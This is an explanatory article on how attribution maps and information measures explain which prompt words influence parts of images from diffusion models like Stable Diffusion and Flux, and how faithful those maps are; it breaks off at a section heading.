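# Explaining Diffusion Models with Attribution Maps and Information Measures: Methods and Tests of Faithfulness

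## How text-to-image diffusion models work and what an explanation of one claims

A text-to-image diffusion model is a neural network that turns random noise into a picture matching a written prompt. Stable Diffusion, Flux and Qwen-Image are well-known examples. The network is trained to predict the noise that has been added to captioned images. To generate a picture, it starts from pure noise and removes some of it at each step. Nobody can tell from the network's weights why it produced a particular picture, so researchers have built tools that try to connect each word of the prompt with the parts of the picture it influenced. These tools usually produce an attribution map, which is a heat map that scores every position in the image for its relation to one word.

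Two other lines of work use similar names for different tasks. Data attribution looks for the training images that most influenced an output (Wang, Hertzmann and colleagues, 2025, *Fast Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models*). *Diffusion Models for Attribution* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses a diffusion model to find which input features another model's prediction depends on.

### Adding noise and taking it away

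Let $x$ be an image, stored as a long list of numbers, and let $\epsilon$ be a list of the same length filled with draws from a standard Gaussian. In the notation of Kong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable Diffusion via Information Decomposition*, the noisy image is

$$x_\alpha = \sqrt{\sigma(\alpha)}\,x + \sqrt{\sigma(-\alpha)}\,\epsilon, \qquad \sigma(\alpha) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha}}.$$

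The quantities under the two roots always sum to 1, and their ratio is $e^\alpha$, so α is the logarithm of the signal-to-noise ratio (log SNR). At α = 4 the image has a weight of 0.99 and the noise 0.13, and the result looks almost clean. At α = 0 both weights are 0.71. At α = −4 the image has a weight of 0.13 and the noise 0.99, and very little of the image remains.

The training recipe comes from Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*. Draw an image, a noise level and some noise, mix them, let the network (the denoiser, $\epsilon_\theta$) guess the noise, and adjust its weights to shrink the squared error:

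$$L = \mathbb{E}_{x,\epsilon,\alpha}\left[\,\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_\alpha, \alpha)\|^2\,\right].$$

Ho and colleagues first derived a weighted version of this objective from a bound on the likelihood of the data, then dropped the weights because the images improved without them. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs, this lowered their FID from 13.51 to 3.17. FID measures the distance between generated and real images, so lower is better.

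Under squared error, the best possible guess of the noise is the average of all the noise patterns that could have produced the noisy image, $\mathbb{E}[\epsilon \mid x_\alpha]$ (*The Principles of Diffusion Models*, 2025). Rearranging the mixing formula turns this guess into a guess of the clean image. At a high noise level, thousands of different pictures could have produced the same noisy image, so the denoiser's implied picture is a blur of all of them.

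A prompt $y$ narrows that average to $\mathbb{E}[\epsilon \mid x_\alpha, y]$. If the prompt is "a woman in a hospital bed", the denoiser's blurry guess at the image should shift towards wards and white sheets. Some researchers prefer information measures to attention maps, and they compute these measures from the difference between the prompted and unprompted guesses at each position.

To generate a picture, a sampler starts from Gaussian noise, runs the denoiser, uses its estimate to move to a slightly higher α, and repeats. Ho and colleagues used 1,000 steps. *What the DAAM* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2022) used 30, with Stable Diffusion 2.0 and a faster solver. Some samplers add a little fresh noise at every step, while others are deterministic. With a deterministic sampler, the same starting noise and prompt always give the same picture, so an experimenter can change one word of the prompt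 and keep the rest of the setup fixed.

Newer models mix image and noise along a straight line. *RefDiT* (2026) gives the formula for Flux and Stable Diffusion 3 as $z_t = (1-t)x_0 + t\epsilon$, where $x_0$ is the clean image and $t$ runs from 0 to 1. The squares of the two weights no longer sum to 1, but up to rescaling this is the same family of noisy images, with $\alpha = 2\log\frac{1-t}{t}$.

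### The parts that the maps rely on

Early diffusion models worked directly on pixels, and training the strongest ones took hundreds of GPU days. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, argued that much of this effort went into detail nobody can see. They use an encoder to compress the image into a smaller grid, the latent, and a decoder to turn a latent back into an image. All the noising and denoising happens on the latent. If the encoder shrinks each side by a factor of 8, a 512 by 512 pixel image becomes a 64 by 64 grid, and each position stands for a patch of 8 by 8 pixels. A smooth heat map can obscure this coarse resolution. Kong and colleagues, for instance, compute their scores on the latent and interpolate them for display.

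The text encoder turns the prompt into one vector per token, which is a word or a piece of a word. According to *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), the original Stable Diffusion uses a pretrained CLIP text encoder with 123 million parameters and a denoiser with about 860 million. *DiTailed* (2026) reports that Stable Diffusion 3 and Flux combine CLIP with a second encoder, T5, and that Qwen-Image uses a vision-language model. These encoders mix information between tokens. The vector for "bed" in "hospital bed" therefore contains some information about "hospital", so a score for "bed" is strictly a score for the vector at that position in the encoded prompt.

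The denoiser in the earlier Stable Diffusion models is a U-Net, a network that shrinks the latent through a series of blocks and then expands it again. The text enters through cross-attention layers at several of these resolutions. In each such layer every image position $i$ produces a query vector $q_i$, and every token $k$ produces a key vector $k_k$ and a value vector $v_k$. The layer computes

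$$A_{ik} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_k/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d})}, \qquad \text{output}_i = \sum_k A_{ik}\,v_k,$$

where $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors. The first formula is a softmax: it turns raw match scores into positive weights that sum to 1 over the tokens.

A toy case makes this concrete. Cut the prompt down to "woman hospital bed" and take three positions in the picture, with invented match scores (already divided by $\sqrt{d}$) of 0, 1 and 2. Since $e^0 = 1$, $e^1 \approx 2.72$ and $e^2 \approx 7.39$, the weights are these:

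| Position | "woman" | "hospital" | "bed" |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the mattress (scores 0, 1, 2) | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| On the wall (scores 0, 2, 1) | 0.09 | 0.67 | 0.24 |
| On the face (scores 2, 1, 0) | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |

The column under "bed" is an attention map with three positions, brightest on the mattress. The softmax makes each row sum to 1, even at positions where none of the words is very useful. The layer multiplies each weight by the word's value vector, so if the value vector for "bed" were close to zero, a weight of 0.67 would contribute almost nothing to the output.

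A real U-Net produces one such map for each combination of layer, denoising step and attention head (a parallel copy of the attention computation with its own queries and keys). DAAM, the method of Tang and colleagues, scales these maps to the same size and adds them up.

Most current leading models replace the U-Net with a diffusion transformer. *TIDE* (2026) notes that earlier text-to-image transformers kept cross-attention, but the dominant design is now the multimodal diffusion transformer, which *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (2024) introduced with Stable Diffusion 3. This design puts text tokens and image positions into a single sequence and runs one attention operation over it. *Restoring Semantic Fidelity for Training-Free High-Resolution Image Generation in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) writes the keys as $K = [K_t; K_v]$, text keys followed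 by image keys, and the values likewise. *Seg4Diff* (2025) splits the resulting attention weights into four blocks. The image-to-text block (image queries, text keys) is the natural counterpart of cross-attention.

The counterpart is imperfect, though, because joint attention divides each image position's attention among all the image positions as well as the words, so the word weights in a row of the toy table would no longer sum to 1. "Bed" could lose weight at the mattress because neighbouring patches of mattress matched better. Word maps are still possible. *ConceptAttention* (Helbling, Meral and colleagues, 2025) builds them for Flux and reports sharper maps from the outputs of the attention layers than from cross-attention weights.

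One more ingredient shapes nearly every picture that users see. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, train a single denoiser to work both with and without a prompt by blanking the prompt at random during training. At generation time they combine its two guesses:

$$\tilde\epsilon = (1+w)\,\epsilon_\theta(x_\alpha, y) - w\,\epsilon_\theta(x_\alpha).$$

With $w = 0$ this is the ordinary prompted denoiser. A larger $w$ exaggerates the difference the prompt makes, which makes individual samples look better but reduces their variety. Many authors instead report the scale as $1 + w$. On that scale, as the textbook *Generative Models* (2026) explains, 0 ignores the prompt, 1 follows it normally and anything higher pushes away from the unprompted guess. Tang and colleagues ran Stable Diffusion at its default scale of 7.5, or $w = 6.5$. An explanation computed from the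 prompted and unprompted guesses without this scaling therefore describes a slightly different process from the one that made the picture, which multiplied the difference between the two guesses by 7.5.

### Three questions about one word

Suppose the model has produced a convincing picture for the prompt "a woman in a hospital bed", and someone asks how the word "bed" relates to the picture. That question could mean at least three things.

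People often phrase the first question as where the model looked. Attention weights answer it literally, since they record which image positions gave a large weight to the token "bed". We would expect large weights at the mattress and the rails, much as in the toy table.

One can also ask how much the word reveals about a pixel, by comparing how well the denoiser can guess the noise at that position with and without the word. The answer depends on whether the denoiser also has the rest of the prompt. On its own, "bed" helps a lot in identifying what a large pale rectangle in the lower half of the picture is likely to be. It may add almost nothing to a prompt that already places a woman in a hospital, because she is probably lying on a bed anyway. Kong and colleagues show this difference for "airplane" in a caption that also contained "turboprop". The word picked out the aircraft when used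 alone, but not when added to the rest of the caption.

A user of the model most likely cares about what would change if the word were not there. To answer this, one can rerun the generation from the same starting noise without "bed" and compare the two pictures. This comparison concerns the whole run, in which small differences can grow over dozens of steps, while the information question concerns single guesses at fixed noise levels. Tang and colleagues found in pilot experiments that even minor changes to the input gave significantly different images, which was one of their reasons for turning to attention instead.

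The hospital bed is a real case from Kong and colleagues. They used a deterministic solver to run a captioned photograph back to noise, then regenerated it with "bed" omitted from the caption. The omission had no effect, and "bed" added little information to the rest of the caption, even though its attention map clearly highlighted the bed. This one example, which they chose for illustration, can't establish how often this happens, but it does show that using an attention map to predict the effect of deleting a word requires an extra assumption.

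All three answers are correct. A map of attention weights, for example, accurately shows those weights. It becomes misleading when someone captions it as something more, such as a map of the parts of the image that the word influenced.

### Faithfulness, plausibility and the missing reference answer

The standard terms for judging explanations, "faithful" and "plausible", come from research on language. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call an explanation faithful to the degree that it accurately reflects the reasoning process behind the model's output, and plausible to the degree that it convinces people. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) states explicitly that an explanation can be convincing whether or not it is faithful, and whether or not the model was right. "Reasoning process" slightly overstates what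 an image generator does, so here a map is faithful to the degree that it matches whatever determined the picture.

Jacovi and Goldberg worry most about explanations that are plausible but unfaithful, and they use a hypothetical system to show how one could pass a test of whether explanations improve users' decisions. The system highlights random content words when the model is correct and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions, even though the highlights are unrelated to how the model reached its output.

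From this, Jacovi and Goldberg draw two rules that apply directly to heat maps of generated images. Human ratings of an explanation can't measure its faithfulness, because a person who already knew how the model worked wouldn't need the explanation. Labels that people supply can't measure it either, because they show what the model should have done, and a good explanation must also cover the model's mistakes. Jacovi and Goldberg also think perfect faithfulness is probably unattainable, since any explanation simplifies, so they ask for degrees of faithfulness on particular models, tasks and inputs. Six years later, there is still no settled way to measure faithfulness. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes researchers relying on various proxies, each with its own assumptions, whose results can differ across tasks and models.

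The difficulty is worse for generated images in one respect. A photo classifier has a correct label to check its output against, but a generated picture has no original, and there is no record of which pixels the word "bed" was responsible for. People can outline the bed, but the outline only shows where the bed is. The word may have affected the sheets, the lighting or the whole composition instead, or had no effect at all. Other words have no outline to draw. Tang and colleagues ask whether to mark "running", in a picture of people running, on only the knees and feet or on the swinging arms as well. They also found that the prompt "a giraffe and a zebra" tends to produce only one of the animals. The missing animal's word then has nothing to outline, although it may well have altered the picture.

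Researchers use outlines all the same, because outlines exist and give a number. *Attention Dynamics in Diffusion Models* (2026) takes the moderate position that attention maps are not ground-truth object masks but still provide a useful attribution signal. The usual number is intersection over union. After cutting the heat map at some threshold to get a region $A$, one compares it with the reference region $B$:

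$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}.$$

Suppose the map marks 30 positions, the outline covers 20 and they share 15. The union is then 35, and the score is 15/35, or about 0.43. The mean over many pairs is the mIoU, which papers often print as a percentage. A map for "bed" that traces the hospital bed exactly scores 1, even if deleting the word would have left the bed in the picture.

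## The case for attention maps

Tang and colleagues built DAAM to find out which parts of a generated picture each word influences most. They rejected two existing families of attribution methods, gradient and perturbation. Gradient methods measure how much a tiny change in the input would change one output number. Backpropagation needs a separate pass back through every denoising step for each such number, so a full set of maps for a 512 by 512 picture would take 262,144 passes, one per pixel. Perturbation methods change the input and compare the outputs, but the pilot experiments mentioned earlier had given evidence against them. If changing one word shifts both the woman and her bed to the left, a pixel-by-pixel comparison mostly measures the shift.

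Attention weights avoid both problems. The network already computes them to make the picture, so collecting them requires no backward pass, second picture or training. They always lie between 0 and 1, which makes them easy to draw. Researchers studying language models had already used attention to see which words mattered, and the image-editing method Prompt-to-Prompt had linked attention to the layout of pictures from Google's Imagen.

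The best argument for attention maps is probably that, in the U-Net Tang and colleagues studied, the prompt affects the image only through the cross-attention layers. The word "bed" can change the image only through the attention weights and value vectors in those layers, so a map of the weights describes at least part of how the word has its effect. A separate segmentation network can only locate beds. If it was trained on the 80 object classes of COCO, a dataset of captioned everyday photographs, it has no output for "running" or "blue", whereas DAAM produces a map for every token, including commas.

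### From attention weights to a heat map

While the model generates a picture, DAAM saves the chosen word's map from every cross-attention layer, head and denoising step. It stretches each one to the size of the final image by bicubic interpolation, which fills in the new positions from a smooth surface fitted to the neighbouring values, and then adds them all up. Write $\tilde A_k^{(t,l,h)}$ for the stretched map of word $k$ at step $t$, layer $l$ and head $h$. The heat map is

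$$D_k[x,y] = \sum_{t,l,h} \tilde A_k^{(t,l,h)}[x,y].$$

To get a region with hard edges, DAAM keeps the positions whose score reaches a fraction τ of the map's highest score:

$$D_k[x,y] \;\ge\; \tau \cdot \max_{i,j} D_k[i,j].$$

This example uses the word "bed" and a picture with only four positions in a row. The model has one head and two steps, with a fine layer of four positions and a coarse layer of two. The weights below are invented, and copying each coarse value into two positions replaces the bicubic step.

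| Map for "bed" | Wall | Headboard | Mattress | Footboard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine layer, step 1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Fine layer, step 2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Coarse layer, step 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Coarse layer, step 2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Sum | 0.4 | 0.7 | 2.0 | 0.9 |

The highest sum is 2.0, so with τ = 0.4 the cutoff is 0.8, and the region consists of the mattress and the footboard. At τ = 0.3 the cutoff drops to 0.6 and the region also includes the headboard, while at τ = 0.5 only the mattress remains. Tang and colleagues tried these three values on real pictures and found that 0.4 generally matched hand-drawn object outlines best.

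Two thirds of the footboard's score comes from the coarse layer, which can't distinguish it from the mattress. Still, results from Tang and colleagues suggest that every part of the sum improves the match with the outlines, including the coarse layers and the early steps, when the picture is still mostly noise. They tested this by building up the sum from either end, a few steps or resolutions at a time.

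The cutoff depends on the word's own maximum, so every word gets a region, however small its weights are. If every weight in the table were divided by 100, the region at τ = 0.4 would still be the mattress and the footboard. Tang and colleagues make a similar point about a comma in one of their prompts, whose map looks substantial once rescaled for display although its scores are weak. A DAAM region therefore shows where a word's weights are highest, but not whether they are high compared with other words' weights.

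### What the maps turned up

With a region for every word, Tang and colleagues could look for traces of grammar in the pictures. They took 1,000 COCO captions as prompts, generated a picture for each, and ran a parser that links each word to the word it depends on, such as an adjective to its noun or a subject to its verb. The ten most common kinds of link gave 8,000 pairs. For each pair they measured the overlap of the two regions, and also how much of each region lay inside the other. A selection of their results, in percent:

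| First word, second word | First region inside second | Second region inside first | mIoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated words | 65.1 | 66.1 | 47.5 |
| Nouns joined by "and" | 58.0 | 56.1 | 38.2 |
| Parts of a compound ("ice", "cream") | 71.3 | 71.5 | 51.1 |
| Subject, verb | 76.4 | 63.9 | 52.2 |
| "oranges", "pile" (in "pile of oranges") | 73.5 | 57.9 | 47.5 |
| Adjective, noun | 62.4 | 77.6 | 51.1 |
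| Words for the same thing | 84.8 | 77.4 | 66.6 |

The other rows should be compared with the row for unrelated words. Two words with no grammatical link already have an mIoU of 47.5, so 51.1 for an adjective and its noun is only a small increase. The difference between the two middle columns is more informative, at 1 point for unrelated words and about 15 for adjectives and nouns.

Some of these imbalances make sense. The subject's region tends to lie inside the verb's, and Tang and colleagues conjecture that this is because a verb gives context for both the subject and its surroundings. "Pile" also covers more than "oranges". But adjectives cover very roughly a quarter more of the picture than the nouns they describe, whereas one would expect the region for "red" to fit inside the region for "apple".

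Tang and colleagues changed a single adjective in a prompt and checked whether the background changed too. They kept the layout fixed by reusing the first prompt's attention maps, a technique from Prompt-to-Prompt. In "a rusty shovel sitting in a clean shed", replacing "rusty" with "metallic" turned the shed grey, and replacing it with "wooden" turned the shed wooden. Similarly, a "spiky" ball rolling down a hill was drawn with spiky blades of grass, and the colour of a car spread into the street around it. They call this entanglement and don't always consider it a fault, since a rusty shovel may well belong in a rusty shed.

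Three hand-built prompts can demonstrate an effect but not measure it. They also show a problem with relying on attention weights alone. The weights were the same for each adjective, so the difference between the pictures must have come through the value vectors, which DAAM ignores. The broad map for "rusty" was a fair guide to where the image could change, but it contained no information about how it would change.

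Tang and colleagues ran a larger study of paired nouns. They thought even an mIoU of 38.2 was high for nouns joined by "and", since a cat and a dog should occupy different places. They suspected that the model mixes up similar things. Using WordNet, a database of word meanings, they found 28 COCO objects that share a category with at least one other. They wrote 1,000 prompts of the form "a giraffe and a zebra", about half with two objects from one category and half with unrelated objects, such as a cake and a bus. Three annotators per picture marked which objects they could see.

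Both objects appeared in 52% of the pictures for same-category pairs and in 61% for unrelated pairs. The overlap between the objects' maps differed far more, with an mIoU of 46.7 for same-category pairs and 22.9 for unrelated pairs. Pictures with more overlap were also correct less often. When the two regions had an IoU of at most 0.4, between 71.7% and 77.5% of the pictures were correct, depending on the type of pair. When the IoU was 0.6 or above, between 9.8% and 36% were correct.

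That makes overlap a useful warning sign, but it is unclear whether overlap causes the failure or results from it. The model may drop the zebra because the two words compete for the same positions. Equally, the overlap may result from the failure, because once the picture contains only a giraffe, the giraffe is the best match left for "zebra".

Other researchers have since used DAAM as a measuring instrument. Wu, Nakashima and Garcia (2023), in *Stable Diffusion Exposed*, studied gender bias with sets of three prompts that differed only in whether they mentioned a person, a woman or a man. All three started from the same noise. A detector outlined the objects in each picture, and DAAM supplied a region for each noun in the prompt. An object counted as "guided" if enough of its outline lay inside some noun's region:

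$$\text{coverage} = \frac{|\text{object} \cap \text{word region}|}{|\text{object}|}.$$

Wu and colleagues called an object "independent" if it wasn't guided. For the prompt "young women having a picnic at the park during daytime", a basket is guided even though the prompt never mentions one, and the grass is independent. Across all their datasets, they found that objects missing from the prompt differed significantly by gender, whether guided or not, while objects the prompt mentioned mostly didn't.

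The comparison between genders depends on swapping words, so it would still be valid without DAAM. The labels are less well supported. In the same example, the park also counts as independent, although the prompt asks for a park and the picture has one. The label is accurate if "independent" only means "outside every attention region", but it would be a strange explanation for a user who wanted to know why there was a park.

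### Choosing which weights to read

DAAM weights every head equally. Park, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Aggregation of Attention Maps Improves Diffusion-Based Visual Interpretation*, average only the heads most relevant to a concept such as "Animals". They score the heads with a method from earlier work by largely the same group. A language model supplies ten words for each of 34 visual concepts. Then, while Stable Diffusion generates random pictures, every head computes attention weights for one sampled word per concept and gets a point for the concept with the highest average weight. After enough pictures, Park and colleagues keep the 30 heads with the most points for "Animals", out of the 128 cross-attention heads in Stable Diffusion v1.4.

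The test used 100 pictures of ten kinds of animal ("photo of a monkey" and so on), with reference outlines from an automatic segmentation tool.

| Heads averaged | mIoU at τ = 0.3 | mIoU at τ = 0.4 | mIoU at τ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 128 (DAAM) | 0.749 | 0.754 | 0.626 |
| 20 most relevant | 0.744 | 0.700 | 0.539 |
| 30 most relevant | 0.770 | 0.777 | 0.679 |
| 40 most relevant | 0.767 | 0.741 | 0.632 |
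| 30 least relevant | 0.665 | 0.617 | 0.465 |

The gap between the most and least relevant heads is large at every threshold, which is good evidence that heads do different jobs. The evidence for an improvement over DAAM is much weaker. At τ = 0.4, the best threshold for both methods, the improvement is about 2 points with 30 heads and disappears with 20 or 40. Park and colleagues also chose to use 30 heads based on the same animal benchmark they used to compare the methods. They acknowledge that they tested only one model and one concept.

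Their most interesting result is a picture generated from the prompt "A mouse and other office objects are on the desk", in which the model drew both a rodent and a computer mouse. DAAM's map for "mouse" highlighted both. The 30 animal heads highlighted only the rodent, and the 30 heads most relevant to "Electronics" highlighted only the device. This shows a user that the model made the mistake of following two readings of the word at once.

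However, all 128 heads helped to make the picture. If the word "monkey" also caused leaves to appear in the background, through heads that score low for animals, a map from 30 animal heads would omit the leaves. Selecting heads can therefore make a map match the object's outline better while showing less of the word's influence.

*Attention Dynamics in Diffusion Models*, from July 2026, leaves the heads together and separates the steps. It sums each word's maps over heads and layers but keeps one map per denoising step, scaled so that its values $p(i)$ add up to 1. Entropy then measures how widely the weights are spread at each step:

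$$H = -\sum_i p(i)\,\ln p(i).$$

For the toy "bed" map, the entropy falls from 1.27 at step 1 to 1.16 at step 2, which means the map has become more concentrated on the mattress. The maximum, for four equal positions, is 1.39. A second set of measures tracks how much the map changes from one step to the next. To compare two words, the tool displays the smaller of their two scores at every position, which shows where both words have weight, and the difference between the scores, which shows where one word has more weight than the other.

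The tests used Stable Diffusion v1.5, with 60 structured prompts and 16 starting noises for each. The maps generally started broad and then settled. For "a red apple on a wooden table", the late map for "apple" stayed on the fruit, while the one for "table" spread over the surface beneath it. These results are unsurprising, and *Attention Dynamics* claims only to make the process easier to inspect. In a pilot, eight users gave the timeline view and their sense of understanding the process median ratings of at least 4 out of 5. The tool divides every run into four named phases, a number chosen for the display. *Attention Dynamics* also warns that users may mistake the panels for proof of causation.

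Some image generators take a reference picture as their main guide. A virtual try-on system, for example, takes a photograph of a shirt and puts the shirt on a person. *I2AM* (Park and Jang, 2024) adapted attention maps to such models, which required changing the normalisation. At each output position, the weights over the reference patches sum to 1. Adding them up to see which parts of the output the whole reference influenced therefore gives a flat map, with a value of 1 everywhere. DAAM doesn't have this problem with prompts because it maps one word at a time.

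Their solution is to compute the weights in both directions. With $Q_g$ for the queries from the generated image and $K_r$ for the keys from the reference,

$$M_r = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{Q_g K_r^\top}{\sqrt d}\right), \qquad M_g = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{K_r Q_g^\top}{\sqrt d}\right),$$

where the softmax makes each row sum to 1. $M_r$ is the network's own cross-attention and, after averaging over the output positions, gives a map on the reference. In $M_g$ each reference patch spreads a total of 1 over the output, and averaging over the patches gives a map on the generated picture. Both are then summed over steps, heads and layers. The network never performs the second softmax. Its match scores are real, but the weights in $M_g$ exist only in the explanation, so the claim to be reading the computation itself needs some qualification here.

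On pictures from Paint-by-Example, a model that paints a reference object into a scene, the new maps located the object with an mIoU of 0.242. DAAM scored 0.181, the same as a box around the entire image, which is the score expected of a flat map. Random boxes covering 10% to 30% of the image scored 0.203, so the new maps beat chance by a small margin.

Park and Jang make a better case by repairing their own try-on model. Maps for single patches showed scattered, misaligned attention in one layer, and the model generated clothes in confused colours. Park and Jang then added training losses that concentrated and aligned the attention. The colours improved, and SSIM, a measure of structural similarity between images, rose from 0.840 to 0.864. FID improved only slightly, from 11.66 to 11.54. Their own score for how well attention stays inside the right mask rose from 0.083 to 0.222, but this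 is hardly independent evidence because the training losses targeted the attention directly.

### Maps for diffusion transformers

According to *Exploring Multimodal Diffusion Transformers for Enhanced Prompt-based Image Editing* (2025), the joint attention table in Stable Diffusion 3 Medium covers 4,096 image positions and 333 text tokens. The map for "bed" is one column of this table, restricted to the 4,096 image rows. DAAM-style averaging is easy to apply here too. *RegionRoute* (2026) averages such columns over heads, layers and the tokens of a phrase like "pixel-art style" in Flux.1-Kontext. It then trains the model to match that average to an outline of the object that should take on the style, so a neat map for the phrase after training is partly a product of that target.

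The structural argument for attention is weaker in these models. According to Helbling and colleagues, layers in Flux also receive a single CLIP vector through modulation layers, which scale and shift the features. Text can therefore affect the picture without passing through the attention weights. The vectors for the text tokens also take in information from the image from layer to layer, so by the middle of the network the vector for "bed" represents more than the word itself.

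This constant updating creates a practical difficulty too. Mapping a word that isn't in the prompt would mean adding it to the prompt, and that would change the picture. Helbling and colleagues avoid this with ConceptAttention. The user lists some concepts, such as "dragon" and "sky", and the T5 text encoder turns each into a vector. In every layer these vectors pass through the same projections as the prompt's tokens and attend to the image and to one another:

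$$o_c = \text{softmax}(q_c\,k_{xc}^\top)\,v_{xc}.$$

Here $q_c$ holds the concepts' queries, and $k_{xc}$ and $v_{xc}$ hold the keys and values of the image and the concepts together. The image and the prompt ignore the concepts, so the picture stays as it was. ConceptAttention then compares the output $o_x$ at each image position with the output $o_c$ for each concept:

$$\phi = \text{softmax}(o_x\,o_c^\top).$$

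The concepts' scores at each position sum to 1, so a higher score for one concept means lower scores for the others. The final map is an average over the last 10 of the 18 layers that keep text and image in separate streams. DAAM records a word's attention weight at each position, whereas ConceptAttention measures how similar the layer's outputs are for the position and the concept.

Helbling and colleagues tested the maps on photographs with known outlines, adding noise up to the middle of the schedule before running them through the model. Their mIoU scores, in percent:

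| Method | Model | ImageNet-Segmentation | PascalVOC, one class | PascalVOC, several classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAAM | Stable Diffusion 2 | 47.6 | 45.0 | not tested |
| DAAM | Stable Diffusion XL | 64.6 | 56.0 | 11.0 |
| Cross-attention weights | Flux | 59.9 | 54.8 | 27.0 |
| ConceptAttention | Flux | 71.0 | 76.5 | 51.4 |

Moving DAAM from Stable Diffusion 2 to XL raised its ImageNet score by 17 points without any change to the algorithm. Comparisons across models are therefore weak evidence of which algorithm is better. In the fairer comparison between the two Flux rows, ConceptAttention leads by 11 points on ImageNet and by more than 20 on PascalVOC. Much of the ImageNet lead comes from letting the concepts attend to one another, and without this the score falls to 62.0. Helbling and colleagues suspect that this attention pushes similar concepts apart.

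A ConceptAttention map shows where the model's internal features resemble a word such as "dragon". It is better than DAAM for finding the dragon, and it works for words that aren't in the prompt. But a ConceptAttention word never influences the picture, by design, so the map can't answer the question Tang and colleagues began with, which is what a word does to the picture.

Later work has mostly used ConceptAttention to locate things in images. *MMDiff* (2026) uses it with general concepts such as "object" and "background", on the grounds that averaging over every token, including articles and punctuation, blurs the result. *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* (2026) reruns the segmentation test on the fast version of Flux, but keeps only the 3,535 of 4,276 ImageNet pictures whose label corresponds to a single T5 token. Helbling and colleagues had the same restriction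 and shortened "Maltese dog" to "dog". In practice, "any word" therefore means any word that the encoder doesn't split into several tokens.

*Seg4Diff* returns to the attention weights and finds that a single layer may be enough to segment an image. It gives Stable Diffusion 3 a noisy photograph and a list of the objects in it, averages the heads within one layer, and assigns each image position to the word with the highest weight. The ninth layer works best. On a 20-class version of PascalVOC it reaches an mIoU of 89.2, compared with 82.9 for iSeg, a method that refines the attention maps of an older U-Net. On COCO objects it scores 62.0 to iSeg's 57.3. The same method scores lower on Flux, with 83.1 on PascalVOC and 50.6 on COCO. These are strong results for raw weights, but the prompt names only objects that are in the photograph, which rules out many possible errors.

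Unlike most work on these maps, *Seg4Diff* also alters the attention, blurring the image-to-text weights in one layer at a time and generating the picture again. Blurring some layers produces clear mismatches between prompt and picture, while blurring others changes little. The sensitive layers are the ones whose features group positions by meaning. This is direct evidence that the attention in those layers affects the picture. Because the test blurs whole layers, however, it doesn't show whether the map for any one word is right.

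In another experiment, *Seg4Diff* replaced the whole prompt with padding tokens, the meaningless fillers that bring short prompts up to a fixed length. Individual padding tokens still had high weights over coherent regions, such as one object or one part of it. Choosing the best-matching padding map for each object gave an mIoU of 54.9 on PascalVOC with the background included. Clean, object-shaped maps should therefore be interpreted with caution, since they can evidently arise even when the prompt contains no words.

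Two other works go beyond reading attention weights. *Vision-Language Binding in In-Context Image Generation* (2026) intervenes on the attention of an image editor to learn whether text or image tokens carry each kind of information from a reference picture. *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language* (2026) attaches a reader that describes the network's activations in words, then uses gradients to estimate how much each attention head contributed to a chosen answer, separately for text and image tokens. Tang and colleagues had rejected gradients because a picture has so many pixels to explain, but a single answer can be scored with one number, which requires only one backward pass.

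## The case for measuring information

An attention map records part of the denoiser's internal computation, while Kong and colleagues compare only its outputs. They give the denoiser the same noisy picture twice, once with "bed" in the prompt and once without, and compare its two estimates of the noise. If the estimates match at every noise level, the word makes no difference to the denoiser on that picture. If they differ most around the mattress, the map for "bed" is brightest there.

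The difference between the two denoiser outputs is worth mapping because, when squared and summed over the noise levels, it equals on average an amount of information, provided the denoiser is optimal. This follows from a theorem about noisy communication channels that predates diffusion models by a decade.

### Denoising error and information

In *Mutual Information and Minimum Mean-square Error in Gaussian Channels*, Guo, Shamai and Verdú (2005) consider a number $x$ that travels through a channel with Gaussian noise. The receiver gets

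$$z_\gamma = \sqrt{\gamma}\,x + \epsilon,$$

where γ is the signal-to-noise ratio, so that $\alpha = \ln\gamma$. The mutual information $I(x; z_\gamma)$ is the average amount by which seeing $z_\gamma$ reduces uncertainty about $x$. Its unit here is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits. The minimum mean squared error, $\text{mmse}(\gamma)$, is the average squared error of the best possible guess at $x$ from $z_\gamma$. Guo and colleagues proved that

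$$\frac{d}{d\gamma}\,I(x;z_\gamma) = \tfrac12\,\text{mmse}(\gamma).$$

As the signal gets stronger, the information grows at a rate equal to half the current error. This holds for any distribution of $x$ with finite variance.

Their most intuitive proof builds up the signal in tiny steps. A very weak signal with signal-to-noise ratio δ carries about δ/2 times the variance of $x$ in information, whatever the distribution of $x$. Once the receiver has $z_\gamma$, the variance that remains in $x$ is, on average, $\text{mmse}(\gamma)$, so a further step of size δ adds δ/2 times $\text{mmse}(\gamma)$. Adding up the steps from zero gives the total information.

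When $x$ is a standard Gaussian, the error is $1/(1+\gamma)$ and the information is $\tfrac12\ln(1+\gamma)$. At $\gamma = 3$, the error is 0.25 and the information is $\tfrac12\ln 4$, or about 0.69 nats.

The noising process of a diffusion model is a channel of this kind whose input is a whole image instead of a single number, and the theorem also holds in that case. The mixing formula for $x_\alpha$ rescales $z_\gamma$ to keep its values in a bounded range, which loses no information. Training a denoiser on squared error pushes it towards the best possible guess, which is the guess used in the theorem.

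### From denoising error to the probability of one picture

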